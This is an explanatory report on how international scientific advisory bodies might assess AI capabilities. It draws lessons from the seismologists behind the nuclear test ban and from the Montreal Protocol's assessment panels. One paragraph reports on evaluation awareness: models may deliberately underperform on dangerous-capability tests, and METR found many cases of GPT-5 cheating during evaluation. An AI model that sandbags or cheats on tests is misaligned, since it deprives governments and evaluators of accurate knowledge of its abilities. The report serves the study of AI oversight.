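# Scientific advisory bodies for international assessment of AI capabilities: their design and their independence from negotiators

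## Capability assessments and the pressures on those who write them

International scientific advisory bodies are groups of experts who give governments a shared account of the facts on a technical subject, usually one the governments are negotiating over. Such bodies have supported talks on nuclear testing, the ozone layer, climate change, and chemical and biological weapons. The newest works on artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly set up this body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in 2025, and it published its first report in July 2026. Its members serve in a personal capacity, which means they speak as individual experts and take no instructions from a government or employer. States negotiate commitments in a separate forum.

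In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had proposed a similar body, a Commission on Frontier AI, where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They expected it to face difficulties because little research existed on advanced AI and because states would try to politicise its work. Both problems affect the central product of such a body, the capability assessment. This is a reasoned judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of what an AI system can do and how fast that is changing.

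### What goes into an assessment

The easiest evidence to collect is a benchmark score, the percentage a model gets right on a fixed set of test questions. The UN panel cites three first. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, and on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Scores like these are easy to compare across models and dates, but a delegate would find it much harder to tell from them what work the models can do.

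METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, offered a translation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff hire skilled people to do a task, mostly in software, and record how long they take. An AI agent (a model with tools, able to act over many steps) then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success *p* against the human time *t*:

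p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the fit. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which *p* equals one half, which is t = e^(a/b). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

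Expert trials come closer to real use, but they take more time and their grading is more subjective. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index. Trials with people also become outdated in a way that exams do not. In February 2026, METR had to redesign a study of programmers' productivity because the spread of AI tools was skewing the sample.

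On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon of any model would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

### Synthesis, direct testing and elicitation

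Experts can collect such evidence by reviewing existing research (synthesis) or by running experiments on the AI system itself (direct testing). The UN panel's report is a synthesis, which suits a body with many members from countries that build no frontier models and lets the experts weigh conflicting studies. But a synthesis is only as recent as its sources. The panel cites RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark on which AI agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks. It calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since.

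Direct testing gives more recent results but requires more: access to the model, computing power and skill in elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. METR's testers begin with a small practice set of tasks, which they use to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run each task in the main set six times. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had a large enough budget to finish. The process takes at least a week or two per model, and METR does not manage to test every model.

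Elicitation can greatly change the result of a capability test. In research on persuasion that the UN panel cites, further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting could add another 27%. A tester who skipped both steps would have reported a much weaker system. A low score may therefore mean that the ability is missing or that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it, and a company or government that prefers a low score can easily get one by doing less elicitation.

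### Why outsiders struggle to judge

High scores can mislead too. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes the answers to a public test, the model may have memorised them and may do worse on similar questions that were not in the text. Testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, though this makes it harder for others to check the quality of the questions.

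A benchmark also becomes less useful once the best models score almost perfectly, because researchers can no longer use it to tell a very capable model from a better one. They call such a benchmark saturated. Time horizons have the same weakness, because the method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Understanding AI explained in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could place its horizon only between 5 and 66 hours. With so few hard tasks left, small decisions by the analysts begin to affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

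METR has kept adding harder tasks to its tests. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty in its measurements, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests again in November with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they lagged on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

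Unlike ozone, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UN panel warns that models could lower their performance on tests of dangerous abilities, either because a person instructed them to or of their own accord. METR looked for such underperformance when it examined GPT-5 in 2025. Its automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, but also found many cases of cheating. The review was not enough by itself. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) acknowledges that METR's confidence in the results also drew on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

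Developers hold most of the data on their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test results that companies choose to share. The results companies keep internal can considerably change estimates of what AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In METR's tests, by contrast, a model from early 2026 already succeeded on half of the tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like OpenAI's as proof that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do.

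Naam is probably right about messy everyday work. METR's measurements can still be correct, because METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, and it reports that performance drops a lot under more holistic grading. An assessment needs figures for both kinds of work. But outsiders could not compare the two for OpenAI's own research until OpenAI decided to publish, and Naam notes that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

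### How quickly an assessment ages

Even if the experts overcome these pressures and agree on an estimate, it can still leave a wide range of outcomes. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over *T* months. Over a two-year negotiation, that is a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, if length doubles every seven months, and 2^(24/4), or 64, if it doubles every four.

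| Time since the assessment | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |

If delegates began their talks with a report that AI systems could handle two-hour tasks, then at these rates systems would be able to handle tasks of 22 or 128 hours by the end, depending on the rate. The longer figure is more than three working weeks. The table includes a ten-month row because that is roughly the interval between the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its next, which the panel's *Preliminary Report* page says will be ready for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

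The multiples assume that the trend continues, and they cover only software tasks, so they may not hold in other fields. A task length 64 times as long also does not mean 64 times the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Even at the slow end of the range, an assessment is wrong by a factor of three after a year, which makes it a poor basis for a treaty limit. This is the main argument for a standing body, with a continuing mandate and regular output, over a commission that writes a single report and disbands.

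### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Few diplomats can check a logistic fit, so they have to decide whom to trust. The standard account of how they decide comes from studies of environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when it is salient, credible and legitimate. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the terms. Advice is credible if its users think it scientifically sound, salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their interests and circumstances into account.

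Audiences differ in how they perceive these three qualities. People who cannot judge the science rely on who took part, how the work was done, and whether the organisation has been right before. Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, and that advice that falls seriously short on one can fail even if it is strong in the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientific authority, but the states in the biodiversity convention largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it addressed. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

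Efforts to make an assessment more useful, credible or fair often weaken another of these qualities. If negotiators help to frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but also more likely to look political. If scientists exclude negotiators to protect their own credibility, they may answer questions that negotiators don't have. Wider participation makes the process fairer but can make it less focused. These trade-offs can be reduced. In southwest Nebraska, where farmers were pumping an aquifer dry, farmers and state managers chose what a groundwater model should test, such as a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model under their own peer review, and two local officials who answered to both sides relayed messages between them.

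Findings about Nebraska farmers may not apply to negotiators in a rivalry between great powers, and Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for balancing the qualities in their framework. The framework is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, since one can explain nearly any failure by naming the quality that fell short. But it does show clearly why an independent advisory body still needs contact with negotiators.

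### Where negotiators and companies can push

Outsiders can influence a scientific body through the choice of its members and questions, the approval of its text, its funding, and its access to data.

Whoever picks the members can choose them for their opinions or their loyalty. AI poses a further problem because much of the expertise is in private firms, which produced 91% of notable models in 2025, by the UN panel's count. Experts from these firms have a conflict of interest that could bias their judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, in which a member withdraws from the question concerned, but this removes the person who may know most about it.

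Control over questions is subtler, since it can steer a report without changing any results. A report on how AI performs on self-contained software tasks will be more alarming than one on how it performs in a company's daily research. A mandate can also require experts to assess risk instead of capability, where their conclusions are less secure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk, although the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. Many bodies have a mandate to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, meaning that they inform decisions without recommending any. Negotiators have a fair claim to a say in the questions, because without it the advice may be useless to them.

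The last and most visible pressure comes when the text is approved. Under line-by-line approval, government delegates must agree to every sentence of a scientific summary before it is published. Even if they cannot change a finding, they may be able to soften it or leave it out. But governments that have agreed to each sentence will find the summary harder to disown.

Funding is a less visible source of pressure. It pays for the secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings, drafts and publications. Donors can also earmark funds for specific purposes, which can advance work on some subjects while others wait. Support in kind raises the same concern. METR is funded mainly by philanthropy and takes no money from the major AI companies, but The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it accepts free computing credits from them in exchange for helping to test their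 models.

Companies have more power than most governments over access to data. In autumn 2026 METR estimated from Anthropic's internal records that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models not yet on the market. Anthropic then used its right to remove confidential material. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), most of the evidence METR considered most useful was missing from the published version, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind the estimate.

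All five points matter more when states are hostile to one another. A government can then keep its scientists at home, block a paragraph, or withhold money or measurements, even while praising science in general. Ho and colleagues thought the geopolitical rewards of advanced AI might make states reluctant to regulate it at all, which also gives them a motive to contest unwelcome findings. Rules written to protect a body's independence may or may not withstand this pressure, and the older advisory bodies have decades of experience with it.

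## How seismologists prepared the nuclear test ban treaty

In the summer of 1958, governments on both sides of the Cold War sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. The scientists agreed on a monitoring network in under eight weeks, but when experts from three of the same countries met late in 1959, they could not agree on a joint statement. A later body, the Group of Scientific Experts, worked on much the same problem in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. It continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War and designed the seismic network that now monitors for explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments picked the experts in both periods, so who chose the members cannot by itself explain why only the later effort lasted.

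### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Underground tests caused the difficulty because a deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and one in the ocean sends sound through the water. When the conference opened on 1 July, seismologists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the force of 1,700 tons of TNT). According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had picked up Rainier no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 km because of a record from Alaska, although that record showed many other signals of about the same strength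 on the same day.

The governments also disagreed about what the conference was for. President Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a ban was coming and the experts would work out the details. American officials expected the experts to find out whether a ban was feasible.

James Fisk led the American delegation, with Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence. About a dozen physicists and seismologists advised them, and the State Department sent three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation, under Yevgeni Federov, by contrast included a very senior diplomat, Semyen Tsarapkin. Experts from Britain, Canada and France joined the American side, and experts from Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania joined the Soviet side, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history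 of the Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there.

The experts accepted only the direction of the ground's first movement as a criterion for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. After an earthquake, it should first move down in at least some places. The method needs clear signals at several stations, and small explosions give weak signals, so the size of the network depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to identify.

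Federov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Western experts objected that a country running its own stations could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires to make an upward movement look like a downward one. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations, a number Federov indicated his government would never accept. Sir William Penney, who led the British, then suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

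Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on Penney's plan, and the conference closed on 21 August. Inspectors would have to investigate the events that the system could not identify, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle who would order these inspections. Western delegates wanted every unexplained event inspected, while the Soviet delegates wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto. The agreement therefore depended on an estimate of how many earthquakes would look like explosions, which the experts had made with data from one test.

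### How new data divided the experts

In October 1958, shortly before formal negotiations began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II nuclear tests, eight of them underground. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the results undermined the summer's agreement. He said the network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, and that lowering that threshold to five would take far more stations. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, whereas the conference had expected 20 to 100. He said 100 to 500 of these earthquakes would occur in the Soviet Union and China.

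The revision followed from how seismologists estimate yield. They measure the strength of a signal as a magnitude, *m*, and convert it into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons. Romney apparently used

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

If an explosion of a given yield has a lower magnitude than previously thought, more earthquakes resemble it, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. American analysts had just lowered their magnitude estimate for the Rainier explosion from 4.25 to 4.06. But only two of the eight underground explosions in Hardtack II had produced enough seismic data to estimate their magnitude.

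Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, another setback for supporters of a ban. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely and argued that better instruments could greatly improve detection. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

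Late in 1959 American, British and Soviet experts met as Technical Working Group II to review the data. The Soviet delegation at first refused to draw any conclusions from Hardtack II, because the seismometers differed from those the 1958 conference specified. The Americans replied that their instruments had outperformed the specified ones. Other Soviet objections had more substance. Fewer than thirty stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in readings from the "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, where a layer in the Earth's mantle spreads the waves out and signals arrive weak or not at all. Including those readings produced lower magnitudes and therefore a higher count of suspicious earthquakes, and each delegation preferred the method that suited its government.

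The working group concluded with a report on its proceedings and four annexes. One annex listed improvements that everyone could support, and the other three set out the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

Later research showed that Romney's figures were far off.

| Quantity | Romney in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide, per year | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
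| Smallest magnitude that a global network reliably detects | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of a Nevada explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| Earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that look like five-kiloton explosions, per year | 100 to 500 | about zero |

Each of these errors made a ban look harder to police. Romney was not necessarily biased, since two explosions provided very little evidence. But the errors had large consequences, because each unexplained earthquake in the Soviet Union was a possible reason to send inspectors there. By 1961 the Americans were asking for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet negotiators were offering three.

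The two sides also came close to agreeing on a treaty limit that would have allowed American tests about four times as large as Soviet ones. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons, because the old, stable rock there transmits seismic waves better than the rock at the American test site in Nevada.

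An early hint of this difference came in March 1960, when Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. The Americans heard that the waves matched those of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales now think the claim was about right.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Nuclear-armed states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Although the talks failed to ban these tests, they led the US government to fund much more seismology. Before 1960 it had spent about $0.7 million a year on pure research in the field, and the Berkner panel persuaded it to spend many times that. American agencies set up about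 125 standard seismic stations, most of them abroad, and by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963.

### A standing group with a narrow task

Scientists from various countries continued to meet occasionally at the standing disarmament conference in Geneva. After one such meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by the Italian member of the group that was eventually formed, explains that the two men wanted experts to work together continuously, with a clear mandate from the political authorities. *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Basham, 1976) records that Sweden put forward draft terms of reference on 22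 April 1976. The conference set up the group three months later.

The group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) sets out its mandate. Under the founding decision of 22 July 1976, experts chosen by governments were to study "international co-operative measures to detect and identify seismic events" that could help verify a comprehensive test ban. In August 1979 the conference told them to continue working on measures that "might be established in the future" for exchanging seismological data under a treaty. Their tasks included writing detailed instructions for a trial of the system and studying faster ways to send recordings.

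This wording did not expressly forbid any subject, but it kept the experts away from the questions that had divided their predecessors. In *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, a confidential paper for Canadian officials, Basham (1977) noted that using the data to verify a treaty was outside the terms of reference. The experts also had no agreed target for the smallest explosion that the network should detect. They could therefore calculate what a network would detect without having to say whether that was good enough.

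Governments also kept for themselves the decision on whether an event was an earthquake or a bomb. Basham (1977), in *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, found that the Soviet, American and British positions on this were similar, while Finnish and Norwegian experts seemed to imagine a powerful data centre that would do the analysis for everyone. The American experts objected to any discussion of explosive yield, so the group moved the subject to an appendix. In the summer of 1977 the Swedish experts removed the appendix's section on how magnitude relates to yield at the American and Soviet test sites, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun treaty talks and Sweden no longer wanted to press anything controversial. That relationship differed between the sites, which would have skewed the 1960 limit.

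The members elected Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman and Frode Ringdal of Norway as scientific secretary, who would turn their papers into a draft report. Ericsson served until his death in November 1982, and the group unanimously chose Dahlman to succeed him. Ringdal remained secretary for all twenty years of the group's work. Sweden was neutral, but Norway belonged to NATO, and from 1977 Ringdal also ran NORSAR, whose main seismic station the Pentagon had paid for. The Soviet Union and its allies accepted this arrangement, possibly because every text needed their consent.

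Governments paid for their own experts and stations. Basham estimated that taking part in a modest data exchange would require about two person-years of work and $60,000 a year from Canada. The costs limited what participants could contribute. NORSAR, though influential, could not afford to host an international data centre, and in 1984 the group was still calling for more good stations in Africa and South America.

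### Meeting with no treaty in sight

The treaty talks of the late 1970s ended without an agreement. The group met nine more times between February 1980 and March 1984, although it had no negotiation to report to and relations between the superpowers were at a low point. Experts from 30 countries took part, and China sent an observer. They submitted more than 200 national papers, which five study groups compiled and summarised. The members adopted the main text of the 1984 report by consensus and put summaries of national research, which reflected the views of individual countries, in appendices. The experts of 1959 had also put their national views in annexes, but they had agreed on hardly any text.

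Politics still affected the experts' work. In February 1977, Soviet experts were slow to provide information about their stations. The American expert John Filson suggested, half seriously, that everyone send seismograms to Basham for standard measurements, hoping this would produce some Soviet ones. A Soviet expert replied that this would be far too much work for Basham.

The experts had a longer argument that summer over how many international data centres the system needed. Several delegates said one was technically enough. The Dutch delegate concluded that any wish for more was political and not the group's concern. The Soviet delegates insisted on more than one, including one in the Soviet Union, and pointed out that the world's weather services had three main communication hubs. The draft went through four versions before the group proposed several centres to achieve "a reliability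 acceptable to all".

The Soviet approach changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador to the conference proposed that countries exchange full digital recordings as well as summary readings, an idea his government had until then treated with caution. Soviet experts also began to attend workshops outside Geneva for the first time in many years. When a Soviet delegation visited NORSAR in May 1987, Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, watched a demonstration of its newest station and told his colleagues it was "amazing".

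### Three joint tests

The experts had divided the data into two levels in their first report, in 1978. Level I data summarized each signal that a station detected, with measurements such as its arrival time and strength. Level II data were mainly the full recordings, or waveforms, which a country would send only on request. The group then tested the system in three large exercises, GSETT-1, 2 and 3 (Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test). The exercises relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so no government had to reveal anything about its weapons to take part.

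| Test | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | more than 50 | 58 primary and 93 auxiliary planned | Arlington |

In GSETT-1 the stations sent only Level I data, over the telecommunications network of the World Meteorological Organization. The test exposed weaknesses in equipment and standardisation. Many stations still recorded on paper, and analysts could spend a lot of time taking readings because the group's format included up to 52 measurements of a strong event. With the Soviet Union now open to exchanging waveforms, the experts revised the whole design in their fifth report in 1989.

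In GSETT-2 the participants also sent waveforms over high-speed links. Each of the four centres analysed the data, and they took turns merging the results into one list of events. The group concluded from this that the final system should have only one data centre. Basham's colleagues had said the same in 1977 but lost the argument. By 1991 the Soviet Union had run its own centre in two tests, and the experts had results to support their conclusion.

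The second test also showed that the software was not good enough at combining data from many stations. A network records a constant stream of signals, and analysts must work out which ones came from the same earthquake. The usual method was to guess a location and search for combinations of signals that might fit it. Ringdal and colleagues describe an alternative that NORSAR had developed in 1989, in which a computer lays a grid over the map, adds up the signals that fit each point, and reports an event wherever the total passes a threshold.

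GSETT-3 was a rehearsal for the treaty's monitoring system. Primary stations sent data continuously to a centre in Arlington, and auxiliary stations sent theirs on request to help locate events. National data centres linked each country to the system. Scientists from many countries worked at the Arlington centre, which listed 99,212 events in its bulletins over five years. The centre started with seismic data and later added data from stations that monitor underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

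Joint experiments can build this kind of trust because each side helps make the measurement. Latter had dismissed the Soviet report on the Kirgizia explosion in 1960 because he had only the other side's word for it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union worked together, outside the group, on the Joint Verification Experiment. Many American officials suspected that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, so each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other bring instruments there to measure it. The two explosions had similar yields, but one of NORSAR's stations recorded magnitude 5.1 for the one in Nevada and 6.9 for the one in Kazakhstan. Ringdal and colleagues write that the dispute over yields then died away, though relations between the two governments had also improved a great deal by then.

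### From experiment to treaty

In August 1993 the disarmament conference decided to negotiate a comprehensive ban, and in December it decided that the talks would take the group's work into account. The negotiations began in 1994 and GSETT-3 started a year later, so the experts tested the system while the diplomats wrote it into the treaty. Many of the experts advised their national delegations, and the negotiators relied heavily on them in drafting the verification rules. The group held its final meeting in August 1996. On 10 September the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3.

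The treaty provides for a monitoring system of 337 facilities with a data centre in Vienna, which received the last of the Arlington centre's software in early 2002. The system's other networks are modelled on the seismic one. The treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, as Soviet, American and British experts had insisted in 1977, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency's secretariat makes such assessments itself. Leaving the judgement to member states protects the data centre from accusations of bias, but each country then needs its own experts to interpret the data, and small countries may not have any.

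The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Why the group lasted

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, gives the usual explanation for the group's success. Its *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group's separation from political negotiations and a mandate broad enough to keep it busy for two decades. It also draws on Dahlman's conclusion that scientists can do useful preparatory work even when governments have not committed to negotiating. Most histories of the group are by former members, who have reason to think well of it. Basham's confidential reports are a useful check because he wrote them at the time, for officials who wanted to know what was going wrong.

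His reports support the part about the narrow mandate. The experts of 1959 had to agree on numbers that would determine how many inspectors entered the Soviet Union. The experts of 1977 faced some of the same scientific questions but could leave out the most divisive ones. They dropped the comparison of the American and Soviet test sites, and in the 1980s the two governments were still arguing over what Soviet magnitudes meant. An expert body that avoids a dispute this way can leave negotiators without the fact they most need.

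Joint experiments contributed less to the group's survival than its admirers suggest. The first large test took place eight years after the group began, so it cannot explain why the members stayed together until then. Norway had wanted to finish a trial by the end of 1978, but the Soviet Union proposed waiting until a treaty had entered into force, and the group postponed the decision. The experiments changed the design of the monitoring network and gave governments a reason to invest in stations, but the Soviet Union became more flexible because it had a new leader.

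States may also have tolerated the group because it let them put off a decision. A government could send seismologists to Geneva twice a year, say that it was working towards a ban, and go on testing. Basham reported that the United States wanted the first report to describe several options "in order not to be committed". Members could also offer stations for the network without promising to take part. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring had already reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. If they are right, gaps in the science were probably not the main obstacle to a treaty in 1976, which strengthens the argument.

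The argument works well for the early years but less well after 1984, when dozens of countries were spending money on stations, communications and data centres, which is more than a delaying tactic requires. American progress in seismology also could not replace the group's work. The United States could monitor Soviet tests with its own instruments, but most countries had nothing comparable and would have had to take its word. The shared network gave them their own data. The group probably survived its first decade because it asked little of anyone, and the preparation its members did in those years probably made it useful later.

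### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Seismologists had an advantage over people who assess AI, because signals from earthquakes and explosions cross borders. On 28 December 1988, NORSAR's instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 km away. A government that refused to share its data could not hide most of its explosions, so it lost little by cooperating. An AI model that a company keeps on its own servers sends out no such signal, so outsiders, including governments that want to run joint tests, need the owner's permission to test it.

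The group could also practise on earthquakes, which are plentiful and not secret, using the same instruments that would later be used to detect nuclear tests. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that anyone can download. Governments could use such models to agree on testing methods without asking a company for access, but the results would not show what the most advanced private models can do. Governments would also have less time to correct their estimates. The seismic experts could correct theirs over twenty years because the rock under Kazakhstan was the same in 1996 as in 1976, but an estimate of what AI can do may be out of date within months.

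Even seismologists sometimes need a country's permission to get recordings from inside its borders. Stations close to a test site can detect weaker explosions than distant stations can, and in 1992 NORSAR and a Russian institute set up a station at Apatity, in north-western Russia. New Russian rules stopped it from sending its recordings to Norway in September 2020, but NORSAR could still monitor Russian explosions from its own stations in Norway and on Spitsbergen. By contrast, AI testers who lose access to an unreleased model have to wait until the company releases it, if it ever does.

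## Industry experts on the ozone treaty's assessment panels

The seismologists in Geneva mostly worked for governments or state-funded institutes. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, also take advice from people whose employers make or use those chemicals. These experts know which substitutes work, but their employers may gain or lose a lot of money depending on what the experts tell the negotiators.

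### The three panels

Article 6 of the protocol requires the member states (the "parties") to review its controls at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. According to the *TEAP Primer*, the Ozone Secretariat's guide for new delegates, three panels supply this information. The Scientific Assessment Panel, with hundreds of scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises on what industry can do, including which substitutes exist, what they cost, and who still needs the old chemicals. Ho and colleagues listed the Scientific Assessment Panel among the models for their AI commission, but TEAP has more experience with experts who have commercial ties.

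TEAP also works much closer to the negotiations. The parties can use "adjustments" to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adjustments take effect automatically, whereas amendments that add new chemicals need ratification. An estimate of how quickly factories could switch can therefore become a binding deadline within a year or two. TEAP usually reports in May or June. Delegates question its members at a working group a few weeks later and often ask for a supplementary report before the Meeting of the Parties in the autumn.

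### The rules for members

Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time, with no limit on reappointment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties last revised in 2012, call for 18 to 22 members, about half of them from developing countries. The panel has five technical options committees of about 20 members each, for refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. The committees' co-chairs choose the other members in consultation with governments. Nobody who currently represents a government under the protocol may join, and all members serve in a personal capacity.

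Working for a chemical company does not disqualify anyone from serving on the panels. Members must declare their interests every year, including patents, shares, jobs, research grants and any advice they give a government on its negotiating position. They must also declare their partners' and dependants' interests and say who pays for their participation. They have 30 days to report a change. A member may withhold information to protect a trade secret or national security, but must say so and then stay out of all discussions on related topics. Neither strong opinions nor the mere possibility of a future job in the industry counts as a conflict of interest.

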